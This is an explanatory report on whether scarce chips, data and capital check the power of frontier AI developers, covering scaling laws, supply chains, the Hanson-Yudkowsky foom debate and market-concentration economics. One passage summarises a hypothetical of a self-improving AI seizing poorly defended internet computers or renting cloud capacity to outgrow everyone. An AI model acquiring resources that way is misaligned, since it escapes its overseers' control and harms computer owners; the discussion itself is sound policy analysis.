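# Whether compute, data and capital limit how far AI developers can concentrate power

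## What goes into a frontier model, and what a gatekeeper would have to control

Power over artificial intelligence would be concentrated if a small number of companies, governments or individuals came to decide who may use the most capable AI systems, and on what terms. Much of the debate concerns frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build models at or near the best capability of the day. They need specialised chips, data centres, large collections of training data, skilled staff and a great deal of money, most of which come from outside the companies. People disagree about whether this dependence limits what a developer can do to everyone else.

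Writers on the concentration of power in AI disagree even though they start from much the same facts. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars, and says that the universities behind many of the founding breakthroughs can hardly get computing on that scale. He worries that authority over AI is drifting to a few organisations because of their incentives, without anyone having planned it. The same costs could also be reassuring, since a company that must keep raising billions must also keep its investors and suppliers willing. Some economists and antitrust scholars see signs of a natural monopoly, an industry that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several could. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, describe the argument for this view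 and reject it. The argument is that training a frontier model costs a lot and answering a question with it costs little, much as with building a railway and then running a train on it, and that a company with more users also collects more data, which improves its model and attracts more users.

### The inputs

Compute means the computing work used to build and run AI systems, and also the chips that do it. Researchers measure the work in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and often count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts OpenAI's use at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 17 times as many as two years earlier.

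Few firms can supply such chips. According to *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Older chips are a poor replacement. In *Computational Power and AI*, Vipra and Myers West (2023) estimated that building a large model on chips from an older manufacturing generation would cost at least 33 times as much.

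The chips then need a data centre, with land, transformers, cooling and electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that a modern one can take tens of billions of dollars and several years to build. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI, and rent most of it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

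A model learns from training data, much of which developers scraped from the web. They add conversations with their own users and synthetic data, which other models generate. Producing synthetic data takes compute, so a developer with enough chips can make some of its own data. Two companies can also train on the same web page, because text is easy to copy. Truth on the Market's *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026) argues that people who fear a monopoly through data confuse valuable data with indispensable data. A private collection can improve a model even if rivals can do without it.

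Skilled people decide which experiments to run and keep thousands of chips working together. Vipra and Myers West note that much of this knowledge is tacit, and that the need for it grows with the cost of the hardware. Salaries are still a much smaller expense than chips. IAPS cites a press report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on employee salaries. Developers also have less control over people than over any other input, because people change employers and take what they know with them.

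Capital pays for the other inputs. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Developers have sometimes committed to spending before they had the revenue to cover it. When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt tied to the buildout.

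The stock market is another source of money. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, the company proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, raising between $56 billion and $62.5 billion before fees. The buyers would not get control of the company. Under the same filing, a company of the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, and a separate trust will generally choose the directors who make up a majority of the board. Investors can therefore refuse to fund new data centres, but they cannot outvote the founders on how the company uses the ones it already has.

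### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an observed relationship between a model's quality and the compute and data used to train it. A language model trains by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how wrong those predictions are. Loss falls predictably as developers add compute and data, but ever more slowly. In a made-up example, if ten times the compute cuts the avoidable part of the loss from 100 to 80, the next tenfold increase cuts it to 64, and the one after that to about 51. Some loss would remain with any amount of compute and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. To keep loss falling at this rate, developers have to increase the data along with the compute.

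Scaling laws predict a model's loss more reliably than the useful abilities people buy it for. IAPS instead relies on test scores, which have risen for more than a decade as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude. It concedes that no one knows whether this will continue.

The shape of the curve affects the concentration of power in two ways. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute gets a worse model, but one far less than ten times worse by this measure. A leader that wants to widen the gap has to multiply its spending. Compute gaps this large exist. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) records that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), combined.

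### Training, inference and research compute

"Compute is scarce" can refer to three kinds of compute. Training compute produces a model. Inference compute runs the finished model whenever someone uses it. Research compute goes into experiments to find better ways to build models, and most of these experiments never lead to a product.

The final training run, which produces the released model, is a small part of the cost of developing it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the three developers for which they could find figures. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6% of that went to the final runs of released models. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax, which had published its accounts to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest paid for smaller trial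 runs, synthetic data and models that were never released. The comparison covers only three companies, and Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the runs from published descriptions of the models. They also measured spending, and because chips sit idle more often during experiments, final runs probably take a larger share of the computing work than of the money.

In its accounts for 2025, Epoch AI combines research and training costs and compares them with the costs of inference and staff. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of its projections near the end of the year and are less certain than those for the other two companies.

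| Spending in 2025, millions of dollars | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | counted under staff | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Anthropic still leaned towards research and training in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that serving customers accounted for less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in that period. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 was split roughly evenly between serving customers and research and training.

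The three uses largely draw on the same machines. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a cluster of Amazon chips on which Anthropic trained in the evening and paused during the day, when customers came back. Some machines suit one use better than another, however. Tom's Hardware attributes SpaceX's decision to lease out its Colossus 1 data centre partly to its mix of chip types, which was poorly suited to training. Anthropic leased all of the data centre's capacity, more than 220,000 processors, mainly to relieve the limits it had placed on its paying users.

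The use of compute that limits an actor depends on its goal, so an argument that chips hold back one actor may fail for another. A company that wants to match last year's best model, and can learn from others what works, may skip many of the failed experiments and need little compute beyond the final training run. Someone who already has a finished model needs inference compute, and more of it with each additional user. A leading developer that wants to extend its lead needs research compute, unless AI systems become good enough at research to need fewer experiments.

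### Weights and hardware

Training produces a file containing the model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable software and chips can run the model. Copying costs almost nothing, and a thousand organisations can run copies at once without depriving one another of the weights. By contrast, hardware capacity that one customer uses is unavailable to others, even though a server can handle requests from many people together. Adding capacity requires more chips, which come at the end of a long industrial chain. In the spring of 2026, the largest data-centre owners were on course to invest nearly $700 billion that year, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) judged that the industry still was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

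Access to chips is much easier to restrict than access to data, algorithms or trained models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists properties that make chips easy to govern. Large clusters draw so much power that others can detect them, officials can measure computing capacity, and suppliers can withhold chips from buyers because chips are physical objects.

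A frontier developer therefore guards its weights, which are easy to copy, and rents its chips, which are not. It keeps the weights on servers it controls, so customers can send questions and receive answers without ever holding the model. If the weights leak, or if the developer publishes them as an open-weight model, it cannot recall the copies. Even if the weights stay secure, another company can reproduce some of the model's capability through distillation, which means training its own model on the first model's outputs. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models in this way. Anyone who copies a model still needs chips to run it, but the original developer has no control over most of the world's chips.

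### What a gatekeeper would have to control

A gatekeeper can decide who gets a capability that others need and cannot get elsewhere. It could be an AI developer, but also a chip designer, a cloud provider or a government that licenses exports. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, a company that becomes gatekeeper to computing power can determine whose models compete and whose start-ups grow.

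Most gatekeepers have limited power, because people can go around them, wait them out or appeal to a court. An all-powerful gatekeeper would have to meet four conditions at once.

1. Others need the capability. A slightly better writing assistant gives its owner no hold over an army or a hospital. AI that did most of the work in an economy might.
2. They have no substitute. A rival's model, an open-weight model, last year's model or human staff can each serve as one. The substitute does not have to be as good, only good enough that people can bear a refusal.
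3. The advantage lasts. A lead of a few months matters a great deal if the leader can use the time to do something irreversible, and otherwise rather little.
4. The holder can enforce its terms, even against states. A company's staff, bank accounts and data centres all sit inside some government's territory, and that government can tax, license or seize them.

Weakness on one condition can undo strength on the others. Even if a developer had the only model worth having for years, it would still need the state that polices its buildings to accept its terms. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, lists seizing control of AI systems through policy, force or coercion as one way a few actors could gain an advantage. A government may then replace the developer as gatekeeper, leaving power just as concentrated.

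The word "power" also covers different things in this debate. Market power is the ability to set prices and terms because customers have few alternatives. In 2023, Vipra and Myers West already attributed it to chip designers, chip manufacturers and the companies that rent chips out. Political power is broader and includes influence over laws and what officials do. Stead and Hobbs adapt the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the likelihood that an actor can carry out its will despite resistance. They reserve the term "extreme" for cases in which AI lets a small group severely disempower most people and the resulting order becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it.

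That last case, control over everyone, goes far beyond market power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, which argues that the danger is among the most pressing in the world, notes that no company today earns as much as 1% of the world's output and that no single institution makes all the important decisions. An actor that took over one government would still have other governments in its way. Market power can fund political influence, which can in turn protect a market position, but each step needs its own evidence. Showing that a few companies control the chips does not show that anyone will rule the world, and even if nobody could, a company could still overcharge hospitals or shape a law in its favor.

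People disagree about whether scarce inputs limit AI developers' power. One view is that scarce chips, data and money limit every developer, because none of them controls all the inputs it depends on. A second is that scarcity creates gatekeepers, since whoever holds an input that others lack can set the terms for its use. A third is that better software, perhaps written by AI systems themselves, could let one developer pull far ahead without more chips. A fourth is that any given level of capability becomes cheap and spreads so quickly that nobody can hold it back for long.

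## The view that scarce inputs keep every developer in check

The most reassuring view of AI and power starts from how much a developer has to get from other people. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Building a frontier model takes chips, data and capital on an industrial scale.
2. No developer produces or owns enough of these inputs.
3. Suppliers can refuse to sell or can raise their prices, investors can stop paying, and rivals can buy the same inputs and compete.
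4. Therefore no developer can shut everyone else out of advanced AI.

The parts of this view come from different writers, none of whom states all of it. They were mostly answering other questions, such as whether one AI project could take over the world within weeks, or how fast AI could make the economy grow.

### The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else. They called such a leap "foom", and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that one hand-coded system would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

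Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse in 1968 and meant to use its own inventions to invent faster. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have saved the project, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights built up across a large community of makers and users.

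In his 16 November post *Friendliness Factors*, Hanson listed what determines how far the best competitor in an industry pulls ahead of the rest. One factor, interdependence, comes closest in the debate to premise 3. When firms need inputs from each other, some of the winner's gains go to its suppliers, which narrows its lead. Leaks of information also narrow the lead, because rivals copy what works. Other factors widen it, including unequal resources and early wins that make later ones easier. Hanson claimed only that leaks and shared standards had made leads smaller in farming and industry than in some earlier transitions, not that leads are always small.

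Hanson developed the point about dependence in *Dreams of Autarky*, which reused an essay from 1999. He argued that people who write about the future tend to imagine self-sufficient units, such as space colonies, factories that make everything on site, or a small group whose technology suddenly takes over the world. Such a takeover would require a field in which the group could make all the necessary advances itself, and in which progress alone was enough to dominate everything else. Hanson thought real innovation doesn't work this way, because advances in one part of the world depend on advances in all the others. Isolated groups become more capable over time, but so do connected groups, which start far ahead.

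Yudkowsky agreed that outside suppliers matter in some circumstances. In *Total Nano Domination* he guessed that someone in 1950 could not take over the world with a modern computer, because the computing industry relies on a supply chain of chip factories. He contrasted this with a nanofactory, a hypothetical machine that builds things molecule by molecule, including copies of itself, so its owner would not need suppliers. He wrote that a 50% improvement in the laboratory is just another news item when using it requires a new factory, but that the same improvement might set off a military crisis if everyone could rebuild their equipment instantly. He and Hanson disagreed mainly about whether advanced AI would remain dependent on suppliers, and less about whether such dependence restrains people.

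Yudkowsky gave two reasons to think scarce inputs might not keep every developer in check. The first was that hardware would be easy to get. In *Hard Takeoff* he described an AI that is improving itself very slowly on a thousand processors. It might seize poorly defended computers across the internet, or rent a huge cloud and use half of it to run a service popular enough to pay for the whole. Each later improvement would then run on far more hardware, which could make the slow process fast. The second reason was that improvements would stay where they were made. AI projects in 2008 used such different designs that one system could hardly use what another had learned, so an AI could change its own code more easily than it could sell the change.

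Hanson answered that new technologies usually appear in many incompatible versions and then settle on common standards, after which people who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share. By 7 December he thought the main disagreement was over locality, meaning whether one project could make most of the important discoveries itself. If a project found twenty deep insights and each doubled its system's effectiveness, the total gain would be about a millionfold (2²⁰), which Hanson considered nowhere near enough for the takeover Yudkowsky described. In a later post, *How Different AGI Software*, he wrote that predictions of a local leap assume that the software behind the first human-level AI will not follow ordinary software's patterns of cost, team size and sharing.

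Neither man's forecasts have held up completely. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison, sides with Hanson on sharing, because engineers now routinely reuse parts of one trained model in other systems. A reader objected that one of its examples, averaging the weights of two models, seemed to work only for image generators. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, but today's language models have come much closer to that than he expected. Premise 1 looks stronger than it did then. Yudkowsky made fun of an acquaintance who insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars, and no one has spent anything like that, but a company with computing bills as large as Anthropic's needs many outsiders to cooperate.

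Hanson's argument is also harder to apply to companies this large, because he was arguing against a leap from almost nothing. *Foom Debate, Again* describes the claim he rejected as a "small project machine in a basement" that could take over the world after perhaps a weekend. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a similar account, in which the team starts with resources that are tiny on a global scale. OpenAI is already far larger than that. A developer of its size can set terms for its customers if it stays ahead of the few companies that could replace it, without having to outgrow the whole world.

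The two men's live debate in June 2011 was closer to the question about gatekeepers. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, they argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Hanson said they would not. Even if he is right, the first movers could still become very powerful, as Britain did after it industrialised first.

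### Later arguments about bottlenecks and equipment

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who research the economics of AI, have written about bottlenecks, which are inputs that limit a result however plentiful the other inputs become. In their review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), they find explosive growth, meaning that the world economy grows by more than 30% a year, plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but they warn against high confidence. The open questions they list include physical bottlenecks in production and how strongly governments will regulate. They expect more from AI than Hanson does. In the interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they reject a method they associate with him, extrapolating from the small share of the economy that AI has automated so far, which would put full automation centuries away. They prefer to ask how many core abilities AI systems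 still lack and how quickly past ones arrived.

A bottleneck limits total economic output, which is a separate matter from who gets the proceeds. If a shortage of chips slowed growth everywhere, the companies that had chips could still take a larger share of a smaller total. Erdil and Besiroglu's work therefore supports the claim that hardware and other physical inputs matter, but it does not show that their scarcity keeps power dispersed.

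In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to doubt a sudden leap. They compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and separate inventing a method from building products and getting them adopted. Adoption is slow because organisations, laws and working habits have to change, and it is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect the large economic effects to take decades. They also distinguish intelligence from power, which they treat as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have far more power than their distant ancestors, mainly because they have better technology. By the same reasoning, a developer with a much cleverer model would still have to get hospitals, banks and armies to build it into their work.

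This counts against a rapid takeover, but Narayanan and Kapoor still take seriously the risk that power will become concentrated. They oppose policies that would confine powerful AI to a few approved developers, partly because such policies would concentrate power further.

*The Chip, Not the Code*, by Gretzinger, makes the strongest case for premise 1. The techniques for training models are public, but a frontier training run takes tens of thousands of advanced chips working together in one place for months. Gretzinger considers a proposal to escape this dependence by having people around the world jointly own a model and run it on their own machines, so that no state could switch it off. Gretzinger says this already works for existing open-weight models. But somebody still has to train the next model in a data centre under some government's jurisdiction, and the owners still have to agree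 on what the model may do. Earlier organisations with dispersed owners tended either to reach no decision or to fall under the control of an active minority.

Gretzinger accepts the facts behind the reassuring argument but draws a different lesson from them. A small number of actors at a few points in the chip supply chain can refuse to supply others, and nobody can get around the refusal in the near term. This is good evidence that developers face limits, but it also means that those actors are gatekeepers.

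### From "no developer" to "no one"

Premise 2 is broadly true today. Even Google, which develops models and owns data centres, does not manufacture the chips in them. But a developer can control an input without owning it. When Anthropic leased all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, other developers lost the use of that capacity for the length of the lease. One data centre is a small part of the world's supply, but enough leases of this kind during a shortage could shut out smaller rivals, even if the tenant owned no chips.

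The checks in premise 3 also differ in strength. A rival gives customers an alternative, whereas a developer may simply pass a higher chip price on to its customers. Investors and suppliers can stop a developer from expanding, but it can keep using the chips it already owns, and a supplier needs a reason to turn away a good customer. Hanson's point about interdependence is a problem for this premise, because suppliers that share in the winner's gains have a motive to help it win. They may also want to keep several customers in business, so as not to depend on one, but the premises don't guarantee that they will.

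The larger problem is inferring that no one can concentrate power because no developer can. Suppose five developers buy all their chips from the same supplier. None can make its own chips or exclude the other four, and the supplier can refuse any of them. The premises and the conclusion about developers are all true, yet the supplier decides who gets to build advanced AI. A government that licensed every chip sale would have the same power. Governments could also take over a developer directly. Carl Shulman, who contributed to the 2008 debate, thought an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would very likely nationalise a company with a decisive lead.

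Several firms could also concentrate power together, even if none could do so alone. A developer might sign an exclusive contract with its chip supplier, or a few developers might trade only with one another. Yudkowsky raised a version of this objection in a 2008 comment on Hanson's *Wrapping Up*. He thought it much easier to show that AIs would not race ahead of each other than to show that, as a group, they would not race ahead of humans. He was thinking of AIs that no longer needed people, but customers facing a small group of companies would have a similar problem, because competition within the group would not help them if its members refused to deal with outsiders.

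The best reply is that buyers still have alternatives when control is divided. A hospital turned away by one developer can try another, and a developer that cannot get chips from one cloud provider can look for a second. Either would be shut out only if every seller refused. This reply is strong wherever several independent firms offer the same service.

But control over AI is also divided among firms that do different jobs, which weakens the buyer's position. A developer needs someone to design its chips and someone to manufacture them, and either can block or delay it. To take made-up numbers, suppose each of three firms has a 10% chance of refusing to supply a developer, independently of the others. The chance that the developer is cut off is 0.1% if the firms are interchangeable, because all three would have to refuse, but about 27% if they are three stages of one supply chain with no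 substitute at any stage, because one refusal is enough.

The low figure for interchangeable firms also assumes that they decide separately. If one government can order all three to refuse, the customer depends on that government not doing so. Common ownership can also weaken the firms' independence. Hanson suggested in 2008 that AI developers who feared being left behind could swap shares. That would spread the gains, but companies that own large parts of each other have less reason to compete for a customer that one of them has turned away.

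## The view that scarce inputs create gatekeepers

The costs that make AI developers depend on outsiders also keep most competitors from starting. If only a few companies can afford to build a frontier model, only a few will own one, and everyone else will have to accept their terms. There are two arguments for this view. The first is that fixed costs limit how many firms a market can support. The second is that when chips are scarce, the companies that earn the most from them can outbid everyone else.

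### Why large fixed costs leave room for few firms

A company pays a fixed cost once, however many customers it has, and a variable cost for each customer. Suppose that developing a model costs $6 billion and serving one customer for a year costs $20. A company with 100 million customers spends $80 per customer, including $60 for development. A rival with an equally good model and 10 million customers spends $620 per customer. At a price of $100, the larger company makes a profit of $20 per customer and the smaller one loses $520. Economists call this advantage economies of scale.

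Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, applied this reasoning to foundation models, large models that companies can adapt to many uses. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, because companies that train similar models each pay for the same work. One model can also plan holidays and check computer code with only minor changes, so its owner can spread the cost over many industries. They expected intense competition in the market for less capable models, where the necessary engineers and chips are easier to find.

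A growing market can support more firms if the cost of entry stays the same, so fixed costs don't always keep the number of firms small. In the early 1990s the economist John Sutton explained why some industries stay concentrated even as their markets grow. Technology sets some costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory, but firms choose how much to spend on advertising and research. Sutton called the spending they choose an endogenous sunk cost. It is endogenous because competition within the industry determines the amount, and sunk because a firm that leaves cannot get the money back. In a bigger market a better product brings in more revenue, so every firm spends more on improving its product, and the cost of entry rises with the market.

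A simple textbook model shows why it matters whether fixed costs grow with the market. Suppose N equal firms share a market with yearly sales of S. Each sells S/N and keeps a fraction 1/N of that after variable costs, because more competitors mean thinner margins. That leaves each firm S/N² to cover its fixed costs. In a $100 billion market with fixed costs of $5 billion per firm, four firms can survive on $6.25 billion each, but a fifth would reduce that to $4 billion and all five would lose money. If the market grows tenfold and fixed costs stay the same, there is room for 14 firms. If fixed costs also grow tenfold, there is still room for only four.

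Frontier AI looks more like the industry that stays at four firms. According to INET's *Neural Network Effects*, developers have increased the compute in frontier models about 4.1-fold every year for 15 years, because larger models have performed better. But the economic model predicts a few firms rather than one, and it leaves out the large amount of compute needed to serve customers. That requirement helps smaller companies, because it means a large developer saves less from its size than a seller of ordinary software does.

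The market also became more competitive soon after Vipra and Korinek's first paper. When they circulated it in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Just over a year later, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reported that 16 developers had models that had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people compare models' answers. The best model would have beaten the second best in only about 55% of comparisons. OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in under 20 months, and many observers thought prices barely covered variable costs. Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit.

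This is good evidence that a few large companies can compete fiercely, but weaker evidence that many companies can reach the frontier, because the model that the 16 developers had passed was by then about 20 months old. A developer whose prices cover only its variable costs also has nothing left to pay for its next model, so it needs patient investors or, eventually, higher margins.

### The loop from better models to more compute

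*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how an early advantage could grow. A company with more compute builds better models, which attract customers and outside programmers. The revenue pays for more compute, and the company can reserve scarce capacity years in advance. Investors can speed this up by paying for chips before the revenue arrives, as buyers of Anthropic's new shares would.

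A company can use the revenue from a better model to buy more compute and improve the model again, but this loop breaks if any step fails. More compute may improve the model too little for customers to notice. A rival may match the model before the company has earned much from it. Chip suppliers may raise their prices and take most of the gain. The loop therefore widens the company's lead only if each round of extra spending brings in enough revenue to outspend rivals in the next.

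INET lists other processes that could tip the market towards one firm or a few. More users give a developer more data, which it can use to improve its system and attract still more users. Users also get used to one system and find it hard to switch. And a developer could use its best AI to build the next one faster than its rivals can. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek considered the effect of user data minor compared with economies of scale. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a market in which a strong enough loop between users and data turns several competing firms into a monopoly. The simulation shows that the idea is internally consistent, but it doesn't measure how strong the loop is in the real market.

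A shortage can also give sellers power by letting them choose customers on grounds other than price. Vipra and Myers West described this during the 2023 chip shortage, writing for AI Now, a research institute critical of the technology industry. Start-ups needed computing credits or contracts from large cloud companies. Even those companies ran short, and Microsoft reportedly rationed hardware among its own teams. Some observers thought Nvidia was reserving its largest allocations for smaller cloud firms and restricting how much it sold to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were designing their own chips. Nvidia gave one of the smaller firms, CoreWeave, early access to its H100 chip and soon afterwards invested in it.

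If those observers were right, three of the richest companies in the world could not buy their way to the front of the queue. The shortage gave Nvidia a way to weaken possible competitors and gave CoreWeave a chance to grow. A gatekeeper can therefore make the market it supplies less concentrated for a while, although the smaller firms then depend on the gatekeeper's goodwill.

### Patel's forecast for 2028

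Dylan Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells analysis of the chip and AI industries. In August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he forecast that Anthropic and OpenAI would control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. His figures are largely his firm's estimates.

Patel compares what a developer can earn from a megawatt of computing capacity with what it costs to rent. Rent is about $10 million to $15 million a year. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year from each megawatt, so it can offer far more than the usual rent and still make a profit. Patel says a company that runs a free open-weight model can also cover its rent, but it earns less than the leading developers and cannot bid as high. As an example, he says SpaceX has sold capacity to Anthropic and Google for $25 million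 to $40 million per megawatt.

At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had about two gigawatts of computing capacity, and Patel expected each to have more than five by the end of the year. He expected the following additions.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI capacity worldwide | 30 gigawatts | 50 gigawatts | about 70 gigawatts |
| Share going to OpenAI and Anthropic | about 30% | 40–50% | 70–80% in his most aggressive case |

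The newest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so companies that buy mostly new chips hold a larger share of the world's computing power than of its electricity. But newer chips can't take OpenAI and Anthropic past half of the world's computing power unless the two companies buy much more hardware. Their share of the total is an average of their shares of each year's additions, weighted by the work each year's chips can do. If they take less than half of the additions in 2026 and 2027, they need more than half of those in 2028 to pass half of the total.

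Patel's figures allow a rough estimate of the share of new capacity the two companies would need in 2028. Suppose they take 45% of the capacity added in 2027 and the world has 200 gigawatts at the end of 2028. They would then need about 92% of the capacity added in 2028 if chips stopped improving, or about 58% if each year's chips did twice as much work per watt as the last year's. The forecast therefore depends on the two companies buying most of the world's new chips in 2028, which they have not yet done in any year.

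Patel gives several reasons why they might not. To get 70% of the new capacity, they would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt, and owners such as Google, Meta and Amazon might prefer to keep their machines. Chip and memory makers can raise prices when they see how much their customers earn. Regulators could stop developers from releasing their best models, or local governments could block data centres. Meta and SpaceX are also building capacity without first finding a tenant, so they can wait for a high price or use the chips for their own models.

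Even if the forecast is right, a developer with a large share of the world's chips might not have an equally large lead in what its models can do. Patel says most leading Chinese developers have at most 200 megawatts each and still don't seem far behind. He thinks the difference in compute doesn't matter much now. It would matter more if most paid work came to depend on AI, because a company with few chips can serve few customers, however good its model is.

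### What it would cost to enter

Suppose a start-up discovers a training method that gets three times as much from the same compute, and decides to build a one-gigawatt campus to use it. The chips and networking would typically cost $40 billion to $50 billion. Patel points out that this excludes the buildings and power plants. Construction takes one to two years.

An established developer with five gigawatts can use that time to learn the method from a published paper, a new employee or the start-up's own product. If it succeeds, it will have the equivalent of 15 gigawatts of ordinary training capacity when the campus opens, even if it has built nothing new, while the start-up will have the equivalent of three. If the start-up keeps its method secret, it will still have the equivalent of only three gigawatts against the established developer's five. To take the lead with one gigawatt, it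 needs a secret method more than five times as efficient as the established developer's.

Raising the money is also harder for a newcomer. Lenders usually won't fund a new data centre until the cloud company has a signed commitment from a customer. A start-up with an interesting method can't credibly promise to rent the data centre for years, as a developer with billions in revenue can.

However, a company can build a strong model for much less than the $45 billion it takes to compete for the lead. Patel estimates that Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts for about two months in the first stage of training its Mythos model. At the usual rent, that would cost roughly $330 million to $500 million. A newcomer would also have to pay for experiments, later stages of training, staff and customer service, but a rich one could afford the training run if somebody would rent it the chips.

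Elon Musk's xAI shows that entering the market was possible, at least for someone with his money. Korinek and Vipra noted that it had one of the three best models within 17 months of its founding, and took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could challenge the leaders. By 2026, though, Musk's SpaceX was leasing xAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic, an established developer that was getting more out of those chips.

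### Nadella's and Konwinski's warnings

In June 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an essay warning of "a few models that eat everything they see". The Miami Herald's *A new AI bottleneck is starting to worry investors* reports that he compared the danger to globalisation, when national output grew but the industries that moved abroad did not return. He feared that AI models would absorb the expertise of the companies that use them, and that those companies' competitors could then buy it as a standard service. He advised companies to build AI systems that learn from the companies' own work and knowledge, so that they could switch to another supplier's model without losing what makes them valuable.

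Nadella has a direct interest in that advice. Ojha, in *Satya's Convenient Truth*, points out that Microsoft owns much of the software in which people work and store their data, but still thinks Nadella is probably right. Battelle Media's *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (2026) describes the essay as a rebuke to OpenAI and Anthropic, which also threaten Microsoft's business. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI and is one of the largest owners of data centres, so a customer who followed Nadella's advice could change models easily and still rent computers from Microsoft. Leo Fan, who founded the start-up Cysic, told the journalists that the real danger was "a compute layer only five balance sheets can afford to build".

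Konwinski worries more about researchers. He warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do the most advanced work only by joining one of a few secretive companies or obeying their rules. His example is an Anthropic policy that could make its model's answers worse, without notice, for users who seemed to be training a competing system with it. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. The episode shows that a developer can set terms for people who depend on its model, and that public criticism can make it drop them.

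Konwinski has a stake in this debate because he co-founded two companies that benefit from a choice of models: Databricks, which sells data and AI software, and Perplexity, an AI search company. He also wants public and private money for an open research centre that he and others have agreed to create. He concedes that even a well-funded centre could not match the largest companies' budgets. The centre could give researchers more freedom, but it would probably not give the public a substitute for the best commercial models.

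### When a few sellers act like one

An oligopoly, a market with a few sellers, differs from a monopoly because a customer who dislikes one seller can go to another. The price war of 2024 fits this description. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an economics paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration is not a reliable measure of market power. A few firms may have most of the sales because their products are better or cheaper. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic held most of the world's computing power, they could still compete for customers.

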